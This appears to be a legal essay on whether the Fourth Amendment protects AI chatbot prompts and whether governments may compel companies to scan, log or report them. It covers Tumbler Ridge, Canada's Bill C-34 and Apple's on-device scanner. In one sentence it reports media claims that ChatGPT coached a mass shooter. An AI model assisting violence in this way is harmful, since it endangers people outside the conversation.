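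Justice Alito, dissenting, compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a client's trips under a contract and uses it to develop its business and attract new customers. A grand jury could demand that record, and the client could not object. He also thought the ruling was pointless, both because Google has kept location history on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants, and because he expected the evidence against Chatrie to stand, since police had relied on a warrant in good faith. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

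The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid, leaving the Fourth Circuit to judge whether each step was supported by probable cause and specific enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed, because police chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a magistrate. Police had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. The day after *Chatrie*, the Court also set aside geofence rulings from Texas and the Eleventh Circuit and sent them back for reconsideration, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (Mealey's, 2026).

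### From locations to prompts

Kagan's reasoning fits a chatbot log well. The log reveals a great deal, users can reread it, and they give their words to the company to get an answer, not to have its staff read them. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, call a chat log the purest example of the kind of personal record the Court described. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a panel discussion, reports the panellists' argument that chatbots are now as essential to modern life as the phones in *Carpenter*. That may be true, but protection might not depend on it, since the *Chatrie* majority doubted that judges could sensibly decide what percentage of people must use a service before using it stops being a choice.

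But the holding covers only location data. Alito wrote that Google search histories still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, although he suspected that the majority would extend protection beyond location data. The opinion also refers repeatedly to phones, so a government lawyer could argue that it does not protect somebody who types into a chatbot on an office computer. That would be an odd distinction, since the company stores the same words whichever device the person uses.

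A better precedent for the content of prompts is *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The Sixth Circuit held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of emails that a commercial provider stores for them, so the government needs a warrant to get it. The court also held that the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional where it allows access to that content without a warrant. Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that prompts are content in the same sense, and that *Chatrie* removes the government's best counterargument. They also warn that neither the Supreme Court nor their own circuit, the Eleventh, has settled the question.

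State courts have disagreed about search terms, which are the closest thing to prompts that judges have considered. *When Queries Become Clues* (Owens, 2026) describes the Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*. In 2016 a man abducted a woman from her home and assaulted her. Police had no suspect, so they got a warrant for the IP addresses of people who had recently searched for her name or address. Google found that somebody had looked up the address twice, a few hours before the attack. The IP address led to John Kurtz's home, and his DNA matched.

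The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his conviction in December 2025 without a majority on privacy. Three of the seven justices held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches. Justice David Wecht wrote that people choose to type their searches, could telephone a restaurant or visit a library instead, and are warned by Google that it collects data. Three others voted to uphold the conviction because the police had probable cause, though one of them added that she would have agreed with Wecht if she had to decide the privacy question. Justice Donohue (2025), dissenting, thought that using Google was as much a part of daily life as carrying a phone. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work on digital searches Kagan cited, called the question close in *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

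Wecht's reasoning now looks weaker, because the government also argued in *Chatrie* that people could live without Location History, and it lost.

In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that police "seized" a man's search history under the Fourth Amendment when they copied it, because Google's terms treated the history as his. It also held that obtaining the history was a search under Colorado's constitution. The court thus relied on Google's terms of service to protect users, while three justices of another state court used them to deny protection. Kerr thinks terms of service should not change Fourth Amendment rights in either direction. That seems sensible, since otherwise a company could reduce its users' constitutional rights by changing its terms.

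### What the statute already requires

For now, users may get more practical protection from the Stored Communications Act, which gives the strongest protection to the "contents" of a communication. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both prompts and answers are contents, so the government needs a warrant. Chatbots are an awkward case because there is no human at the other end, but courts have treated traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, and they have counted search queries as contents. Surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell reached the same conclusion as Pfefferkorn from the Act's legislative history, and argue that a message can have contents even if no second person receives it.

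The government seems to agree. The agent's affidavit in the Maine case cited the Act's rules on contents, although Pfefferkorn admits the agent may have copied the paragraph from an old template. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. OpenAI says it will disclose users' content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is looser and also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

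A statute is weaker protection than the Constitution because Congress can amend it. A law ordering companies to pass prompts to an agency could include its own exception to the Act, leaving only the Fourth Amendment as a ground for objecting.

### The company as a party to the conversation

The strongest argument against protecting prompts is that a chatbot company receives the user's message itself and answers it, whereas an email provider carries a message to somebody else. The Supreme Court held in *On Lee v. United States* (1952) and *United States v. White* (1971) that a person who confides in someone takes the risk that the listener is working for the police. Alito made a related point in *Chatrie*, saying that if a robber wrote a private memoir, the police could ask his proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union. An AI company may be in the same position as the proofreader.

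A few rulings lean against protecting prompts. FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, and seized about thirty-one documents recording his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had used Claude to work out defence arguments and claimed attorney-client privilege over the documents. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim. The judge wrote that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The judge also quoted a January 2026 order in a copyright suit against OpenAI, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to an AI chatbot service.

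*Heppner* is weak authority on the Fourth Amendment. Privilege is a narrow exception to the rule that courts may hear all relevant evidence. A diary has no privilege either, yet police still need a warrant to take it from a house. The agents in *Heppner* had a warrant, and Heppner's lawyers did not challenge it. The ruling also left open how a different privacy policy, or a tool that is not open to the public, would change the analysis (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Both the ruling and the copyright order came before *Chatrie*.

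The comparison with a human listener has problems too. A friend who informs on somebody chooses to repeat what they remember, while a company under a court order must hand over an exact transcript. The Court also held that users had not really shared their location data with Google, even though Google used it to sell advertisements.

The argument would be stronger if people at the company routinely read conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action over alleged review by outside contractors. The government could cite that allegation to argue that users had exposed their chats to strangers. But the suit claims that OpenAI misled users about the review, and it is hard to see how people knowingly accept a risk hidden from them.

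In June 2026 a court came close to ruling on this question. Prosecutors sought the ChatGPT records of Richard Kim, a former chief executive accused of defrauding investors. Lee (2026) reported in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that Kim's lawyers called the demand too broad and said it would reveal their work, and that Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she then refused to quash the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items. Because the government had a warrant, she did not have to decide whether it needed one to obtain ChatGPT records.

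Such cases are becoming common. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that the Washington Post counted at least 12 court cases in two years that used chatbot logs. Judges can keep avoiding the constitutional question until investigators try to get a log without a warrant or with one that is too broad. The best guess is that a judge who had to answer it now would hold that the content of prompts is protected.

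### How much does a filter search?

If the police ask OpenAI for every account that entered a certain phrase, OpenAI's software has to go through millions of people's conversations to find a handful. If prompts are protected, the question is whether the police have searched millions of people or a handful.

In the Volokh Conspiracy post *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"*, Kerr sets out three possible measures of a search's size: the size of the database, the filter setting, and the output. He mainly chooses the filter setting because he thinks a search extends only as far as it exposes information to human observation, expressly or by implication. Output alone is a poor measure because an empty result can be revealing. If a filter for people who asked about HIV treatment finds no one in a town, police have learned something about everyone there. Under Kerr's approach,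 the Maine warrant was a tiny search, because the agents learned about one man and, about everyone else, only that they had not asked that question about Sherlock Holmes.

Civil liberties lawyers judge the breadth of a search by the whole database searched. In a brief in *Kurtz*, Mishkin, Crocker and Lynch (2024) argued that a keyword warrant is a general warrant because it searches the private data of billions of people without probable cause. The NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, made the same argument in support of Chatrie about the location data of millions of people.

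*Chatrie* partly supports each side. The majority said that police searched when they "acquired" the data, which fits Kerr's position. But Gorsuch wrote that the government had already searched when it compelled Google to "rummage" through Chatrie's data at the first step. Kagan also refused to treat taking a small slice of data as a small intrusion when the police could have taken any slice they wanted.

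Kerr's answer is more workable. If every scan of a large database were a search of everyone in it, even the Maine warrant would be unconstitutional, although the agents had described one person about as exactly as possible without a name. Owens takes a middle position, arguing that obtaining search queries is a search but that a keyword warrant can be valid if it is limited to specific terms, times and places. In *Kurtz*, few people would have had an innocent reason to look up that address that afternoon. Even so, as Chief Justice Todd (2025) noted in a concurring opinion, the court had to consider whether police had probable cause when they had no suspect and no direct evidence that the attacker had used Google.

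One drawback of Kerr's answer is that it would let software read everything, as long as people see only what the software flags. This makes it the best academic support for a law requiring companies to scan prompts, but it would not be enough on its own to uphold such a law. People would see each flagged conversation, and an agency that received one would need a warrant or an exception. A magistrate considering a reverse warrant can also ask whether a match is likely to help solve a crime that has already been committed, whereas a scanning programme starts with no crime to compare a match with.

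### Prompts as speech

The First Amendment also protects asking questions to form opinions. In *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), officers looking for communist literature had taken a man's books and papers, and the Supreme Court required a warrant to describe such things with "scrupulous exactitude". The Colorado court applied that standard to search histories in *Seymour*. Suarez and Mieczkowski think it fits prompts even better, since a prompt is often a paragraph of somebody thinking aloud rather than a few search words. They suggest that the First Amendment may give users as strong an objection as the Fourth.

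A warrant can still cover prompts under this standard, but it must describe them more carefully. The Maine warrant would probably have passed. A demand for everyone who asked how to organise a protest near an immigration office probably would not, because the description covers mostly lawful speech. The standard should also matter for filters. A filter for instructions to culture a particular pathogen would pick up few political opinions, while one for "extremism" would pick up many.

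Someone has to raise the objection, though, and Kim could do so because he knew about the demand for his records. If a gag order stops a company from telling its users about a warrant, only the company is in a position to object. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would go to court in that situation over a warrant for prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status.

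## After Tumbler Ridge: duties to log, scan and report prompts

In the cases about Chatrie's phone and Kurtz's searches, police were looking for whoever had committed a known crime. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software flagged the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the crime. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees looked at the posts, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a Minnesota law journal. They discussed telling the police but decided against it because the account did not meet the company's standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

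On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then shot herself (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had been using a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

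The police had information that the company lacked. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and their lawful owner then petitioned to get them back. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, cites these facts in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* to argue that the people closest to the danger already had plenty of warning.

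### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, then wrote to the minister for artificial intelligence that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier, so that staff could refer a user who never mentioned a target, a method or a date. The letter added that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

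BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the AI minister then said OpenAI would recheck old flagged cases against the new standard, though the company did not confirm this when asked. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published days later, describes the process. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a smaller group that assesses the risk in more depth. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

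OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not disclose how many led to an arrest or how many it had made before July. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

Referrals to police can turn out very differently. In Florida, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the logs to the county sheriff, and detectives compared them with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days, accusing him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies the accusation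 and complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's answers. The Florida case probably went more smoothly because the detectives had other evidence of what the man meant.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has made referrals to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026), a consultant writing on his own site, counts two referrals within six weeks and notes that the company has published no threshold for making them.

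Outsiders still know little about the original decision. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, and the commissioner's office ordered it to in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. Several victims and families are suing.

### Canada's bill leaves the decision to the company

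The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would ban social media accounts for children under 16 and regulate chatbots. CIPPIC, an internet-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, had already pointed out that restricting access does not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour.

The bill only partly answers that question. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main chatbot duty as applying when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must immediately interrupt the conversation, then direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this duty is almost certainly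 a direct response to the shooting.

C-34 does not require operators to notify the police. They must publish a digital safety plan that includes their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police when content gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, and statistics on the notifications they made. A company with no such criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The bill also does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations may require technology to stop people uploading child abuse material. Social media operators, but apparently not chatbot companies, must keep posts that incite violence or terrorism for a year after removing them. Penalties can reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for the worst offences can reach C$20 million or 5%.

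Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, doubts that the duty to interrupt can work without surveillance. In an Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions, he argues that a company can't find the conversations it must interrupt without checking all the others, and that large penalties will push it to tell the police too much. He is right that the company must check every conversation, but a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, so noticing a threat and offering a helpline intrudes very little. The intrusion grows if the company stores the flag or passes it on. The bill addresses neither, which is a weakness.

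The bill has not become law. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the House of Commons heritage committee planned hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December, the committee had one day of testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister says he is open to changes, and his party's majority lets him decide which ones pass. In September, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not tell whether he meant C-34 or a new bill. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a Criminal Code change, according to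 The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### What American law requires today

If the same thing had happened in the United States, OpenAI would have broken no law. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. Van Dort found no federal law, including that Act, that compels a provider to do so.

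Three state laws impose related duties, but none requires a company to keep its users' conversations or give the police a user's name. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they made such referrals, without identifying anyone. New York has a similar rule on detecting suicidal thoughts. California's SB 53, also in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. It covers incidents such as stolen models, loss of control and disasters that kill or injure more than 50 people, so one user's plan to attack a school would not normally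 count.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Van Dort thinks the law should require AI companies to report serious threats. Public safety, she argues, now depends on each company's private judgment, made without clear guidelines. She would model the duty on section 2258A, which requires companies to report child abuse images. Companies would report serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. That would spare the companies a decision they are badly placed to make. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report suspected threats to life. Diab, who opposes the idea, concedes that Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious payments.

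He replies that a bank can examine an actual payment, while an AI company has only fragments of language. People use chatbots to write crime novels and to vent about their bosses. Professional threat assessors look at a person's history and access to weapons, neither of which appears in a chat window. He argues that Van Dort's experts would not fix this, because the tipline would receive the same fragments.

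That is true of a tipline that works alone, but the police in British Columbia had the history and OpenAI had the conversations, and a report would have put the two together. So missing context seems a better argument for sharing carefully than for not sharing at all. It is also a strong argument against sending officers to somebody's door because of a chat alone, and the Brazilian case suggests that any report should include the chatbot's side of the conversation.

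A second objection is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. The stakes are large, since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 1.2 million people a week have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Defenders of a reporting duty can answer that the law could exempt self-harm, as OpenAI's referral policy does. They can also point out that California's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision made therapists responsible for protecting people their patients threaten, and this did not end therapy. Companies already read flagged chats and call the police, so a published rule might frighten users less than a secret one. The therapist comparison is limited, because a therapist knows the patient and software does not. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would stop confiding, so the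 objection can't yet be dismissed.

Companies might also report far too much if they risk a fine for each threat they miss but nothing for each false report. Van Dort acknowledges that a police visit can startle an innocent person and end badly. A law could reduce the pressure to over-report by punishing only knowing failures to report and protecting decisions made in good faith.

### Two million false alarms a day

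Suppose people send chatbots 2 billion messages a day, and 200 of those messages contain a real threat. A detector catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. These numbers are invented, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be good for software that has to judge what somebody means.

The detector finds 180 threats and misses 20. It also flags about 2 million harmless messages. The chance that a flagged message is real is therefore

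180 ÷ (180 + 2,000,000) ≈ 0.009%,

or about one in 11,000. The detector isn't to blame so much as the rarity of what it is looking for. And 200 a day may be generous, given that OpenAI refers about two cases a day. With two real threats a day, only about one flag in a million would be real.

These figures matter in a special-needs case because courts weigh how well the programme works. The Michigan sobriety checkpoint in *Sitz* caught 1.6% of the drivers it stopped, and about 0.14% of the customs drug tests in *Von Raab* came up positive. Only one in 11,000 of a scanner's flags would be right, and the hit rate falls to one in 11 million if a court counts every scanned message as a search. A government lawyer would answer that *Sitz* left the choice of method to officials and *MacWade* declined to look closely at the numbers, and that answer might well succeed. But the false alarms also count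 as intrusion, since strangers would read 2 million harmless messages a day if people review the flags. A one-in-11,000 chance of being right is also far below the "fair probability" that police need for a warrant.

A second stage would remove most of the false alarms. If another program reads the whole conversation around each flagged message, and keeps 90% of the real threats and 1% of the false ones, that leaves 162 real threats and about 20,000 false alarms, so about one in 125 is real. At five minutes each, about 210 people working eight-hour days could read them all. Without the second program, it would take about 21,000 people. If the human readers then keep 80% of the real threats and 1% of the rest, about 130 real cases and 200 false ones go to the police. Around two in five referrals would be right, a higher rate than that of the drug roadblocks in Indianapolis.

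This calculation assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes, but some will be related, because a convincing chapter of a thriller may fool the second program for the same reason it fooled the first. Every stage also loses real threats, and in the example 70 of the 200 never reach the police. The software flagged Van Rootselaar's account, but it was lost at the human stage. Staffing matters too. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

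The second stage would do most to justify the reports to a court, because the police would receive reports on only a few hundred people a day. It would do less to justify the scanning. If the law compelled the review, a court would probably treat the reviewers as government agents, and the 20,000 conversations they read would be part of the government's search.

### Five laws Congress could pass

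The five designs below are ordered from least to most intrusive. No court has ruled on any of them, so what follows is prediction.

**Retention only.** Congress could order companies to keep prompts and answers for, say, a year, and let investigators see them only with a warrant. The order would make the government responsible for the record-keeping, but keeping a record is probably not a search. The controlling precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld a duty on banks to keep copies of customers' cheques. The Court noted that the banks were parties to the transactions and that the government could get the records only through existing legal process. *Patel* likewise did not disturb the hotels' duty to keep a register. The government would not have to show a special need, because investigators would need a warrant each time they looked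 at the records.

A user could object that the forced copy is a seizure, as the Colorado court in *Seymour* held when police copied a search history. A user could also argue that *Carpenter* has undermined *Shultz*, because a year of chats reveals more than a year of cheques and a retention law creates an archive that lets police look back at everyone. The government's case is still good, particularly if the retention period is short. It is less clear that the law would achieve much. OpenAI received only 146 requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and retention wouldn't help with a person whom nobody has thought to investigate. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can already tell a provider to preserve a particular account's records for 90 days while they get a warrant.

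A law could let a company choose whether to scan but require it to report any serious threat it came to know about. Courts would probably treat the scanning as private, following the decisions on section 2258A and email. The compelled report is harder to defend, because it would give the government the content of a conversation, and acquiring that is probably a search after *Chatrie*. But under *Jacobsen*, it is not a search for the government to see a conversation that an employee has already read. A law limited to imminent danger could also rely on the emergency exception. The law would therefore probably be upheld without a special-needs justification, provided that the company sends only what its staff have read.

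Whether a reporting duty helps would depend on its threshold. OpenAI's staff read Van Rootselaar's posts and concluded that there was no imminent threat, so a duty to report known imminent threats would not have applied. Van Dort admits that her proposal may not resolve such cases. C-34 uses a lower standard for its statistics, reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. That standard might have covered this case, but it would produce many more false reports and fit the emergency exception less well.

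Officials can also get a similar result without a law. Canada's justice minister said the government would regulate if OpenAI did not change, and the company promised to keep strengthening its referral rules with the government's help. Diab prefers such negotiated standards to a statute. If American officials did the same, a defendant could cite the "encouragement" that made the government responsible in *Skinner*. The company could answer that it had changed its criteria before anyone threatened it, as O'Leary claimed in the letter, and that argument would probably succeed.

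**Scanning for listed dangers.** A law could require companies to check every conversation for a short list of dangers, such as making a pathogen or planning a mass killing, and to respond by refusing the request or closing the account. Nothing would go to the police without a separate legal process. Because the law would compel the scanning, it would be state action under *Skinner*. A court would probably also find a search, at least where staff read the flagged chats. On Kerr's view that a search extends only to what people see, only those chats would have been searched. If software alone refused the request and kept no record, the government would have a reasonable argument that no search occurred.

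The result would then depend on the special needs doctrine, with *Skinner* and *MacWade* supporting the government and *Edmond* weighing against it. The purpose would probably pass as long as the list stayed short and the company responded only by refusing or closing accounts. The hit rate is very low, but the Court accepted a low hit rate in *Sitz*. The more damaging argument may be that a determined attacker can download a model and run it at home, where no company scans the prompts. The plaintiffs in *MacWade* lost with a similar argument, that an attacker could use another subway station, but this one could go either way.

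**Scanning with automatic referral.** If the same scanner sent its flags straight to the police, there would be state action and a search for the same reasons, but the special-needs justification would probably fail under *Ferguson*. Automatic referral would also remove the reviewers who would have thrown out most of the false alarms, so in the example above the police would receive 2 million flags a day. The government's best hope would be a different and much better law that referred only imminent threats a person had confirmed, which it could defend as an emergency measure.

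The first people caught under such a law might go to prison even if they proved that the scanning was unconstitutional. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed evidence that an officer had found while relying in good faith on a statute that authorised warrantless inspections, even though a court later struck the statute down.

**Direct access to all logs.** Finally, Congress could give an agency a copy of all the logs, or a connection to search them at will. The government would do the searching itself, so state action would not be in dispute, and after *Chatrie* there would be little dispute that it was a search. The government would lose under *Chatrie* and the *Keith* case. A judge blocked even the monthly transfer of Airbnb's host records. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit suggested that the NSA's former bulk collection of Americans' phone records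 may well have been unconstitutional, even though those records did not include what was said on the calls.

Yearly court approval, as under Section 702, would not give officials a reason to collect any particular person's chats. When officials have a reason, they can get a warrant or, in an emergency, ask the company to hand over the messages immediately. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first six months of 2026.

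## Apple, the EU and scanning on the user's device

The five laws that Congress might pass all concern conversations on a company's servers. A person who runs a downloaded model on a laptop never contacts a server, so a government that wanted to check that person's conversations would have to put a scanner on the laptop. Apple designed such a scanner for photographs in 2021 and abandoned it before launch.

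### Thirty matches

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021, together with two other child-safety changes. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021), a critical guide from a Washington think tank, treats the three separately because they affected different products and different people. The most disputed one looked for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service. It would have worked in four steps:

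1. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute a fingerprint of it with NeuralHash, a neural network that did the same kind of fuzzy hashing as PhotoDNA.
2. The phone would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list of known images. The owner could not read the list or learn the result.
3. The phone would upload the photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted record of the result and a small copy of the picture. Each matching voucher held one share of a key, and Apple could open the matching vouchers only after it had collected enough shares.
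4. Apple's servers would then run a second, independent matching program on the small copies, and an employee would look at them before Apple reported anyone.

Apple planned to set the threshold at 30 matching images. According to *Apple to tune CSAM system*, the company promised never to choose a threshold that would send more than one account in a trillion to review by mistake. Phones would also send fake vouchers so that Apple could not count anyone's matches below the threshold.

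A threshold greatly reduces errors. Suppose the program wrongly matched one photo in a million (an invented figure) and somebody had a million photos. The chance of at least one false match would be 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, but the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in 10³². This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true if somebody takes a burst of nearly identical photos or creates false matches on purpose.

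Within two weeks, a developer known as Asuhariet Ygvar had extracted a version of NeuralHash from software already on Apple devices and published it. Others quickly used it to make collisions, which are different pictures with the same fingerprint. An attacker could in theory send a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures that matched the list. Apple had planned for this by choosing a second matching program that would reject pictures altered to fool the first, as the security blog Educated Guesswork explains. Evasion seems harder to stop, because a person with a copy of NeuralHash could alter an illegal picture until it no longer matched, and the second program would never check it.

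Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 its privacy director, Erik Neuenschwander, defended dropping it by arguing, as the plan's critics had, that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

### More private than a server?

Apple had a serious argument for its design. A company that scans on its servers must be able to read everything its customers store there. If the phone does the checking instead, it can report only the matches to the company, which could protect everything else with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The same argument applies to AI, because if phones checked prompts, the AI company would not need to keep a log of harmless ones for its safety staff to search.

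Security researchers replied that a phone's owner has no control over what the scanner looks for. In a 2021 paper, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a group of them argued that scanning on devices amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Apple's system checked only photos on their way to iCloud, but that limit was set in software. A government could order Apple to check the rest of the phone, or to add political images to the list, and the owner would see no difference. Apple said it would refuse, but a valid law is harder for a company to refuse than a request.

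Which side is right depends on what the scanner replaces. A scanner on the phone is probably an improvement for people whose photos are already stored unencrypted on a server that scans them. For people who send encrypted messages or run a model at home, any scanner that reports to someone else makes things worse, because no outsider could read their material before.

### Putting the check on an AI user's device

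A chatbot app could scan each prompt before sending it to the server and each answer before showing it. This is close to Apple's design, since the user was already about to send the words to a company. When the model runs entirely on the device, nothing from the conversation would leave it unless a scanner reported suspicious prompts.

Such a law would also be hard to enforce, because a person who downloads a model has all its files and could delete a scanner that came with it. Congress could respond by requiring Apple, Google and Microsoft to build the scanner into their operating systems, or by making it a crime to remove one. But an operating system can't always tell which program is an AI model, so a reliable scanner might have to watch nearly everything the user typed, and a law requiring that would be harder to defend in court.

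No US court has considered a law like this. Because the law would compel the scanning, there would be little dispute that the scanning is state action. The remaining questions are whether it counts as a search and, if so, whether an exception allows it.

### A government program inside the phone

The comparison with the tracker on the Jeep in *Jones* works best for a scanner that arrives in an update to a phone somebody already owns. The government has a better argument when a new phone comes with the scanner installed. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), drug agents put a radio beeper in a can of ether with the consent of its owner, an informant, who then sold the can to the suspects. The Supreme Court held that transferring the can with the beeper inside was neither a search nor a seizure. The majority in *Jones* kept that rule because the suspect in *Karo* had accepted the can as it came,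 and a buyer of a new phone arguably does the same. But the Court also held in *Karo* that using the beeper to learn what was inside a private house was a search, and the government would learn a good deal more from a program reading prompts on a home computer than from a beeper showing where a can is.

The leading case on phones is *Riley v. California* (2014). San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags and arrested him after finding guns in his car. An officer searched his smartphone and found signs that he belonged to a gang, and a detective later found photographs of him with a car that police had linked to a shooting. Police may normally search whatever an arrested person is carrying without a warrant, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply that rule to the data on a phone. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that searching a phone would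 typically reveal more than searching a whole house.

*Riley* doesn't settle the question, because everyone in that case accepted that an officer who scrolls through a phone is searching it. The government would argue that a scanner reveals nothing to anyone unless it finds a match. *Riley* still makes it harder for the government to rely on safeguards it writes for itself. Prosecutors had suggested that agencies could adopt protocols for data that a phone reaches over the internet, and Roberts answered that the founders had not fought a revolution "to gain the right to government agency protocols".

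If scanning on the device is a search, the government would need the special-needs doctrine, and its case would be weaker than for scanning on servers. A phone or computer is even harder to give up than a chatbot, and part of the search would happen at home, where the Court is most protective. Courts would very probably strike down a law requiring flagged prompts to be sent from people's devices to the authorities.

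A law that only required the device to refuse dangerous requests, and to report nothing, would have a much better chance of surviving a Fourth Amendment challenge. As with a filter on a company's server, no official would acquire any data. A user could still argue under *Jones* that the government had occupied the device, but occupying property is a search only if the government does it to get information. A challenge would have to rest on other grounds, such as the First Amendment. A determined user could remove the filter, so the law would probably do more to stop impulsive people than careful ones.

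### Drug dogs and their limits

A government that also wanted reports would try to show that a scanner is like a drug dog. Courts treat a dog's sniff as a binary search, a test that reveals only whether one unlawful thing is present, and hold that it is not a Fourth Amendment search.

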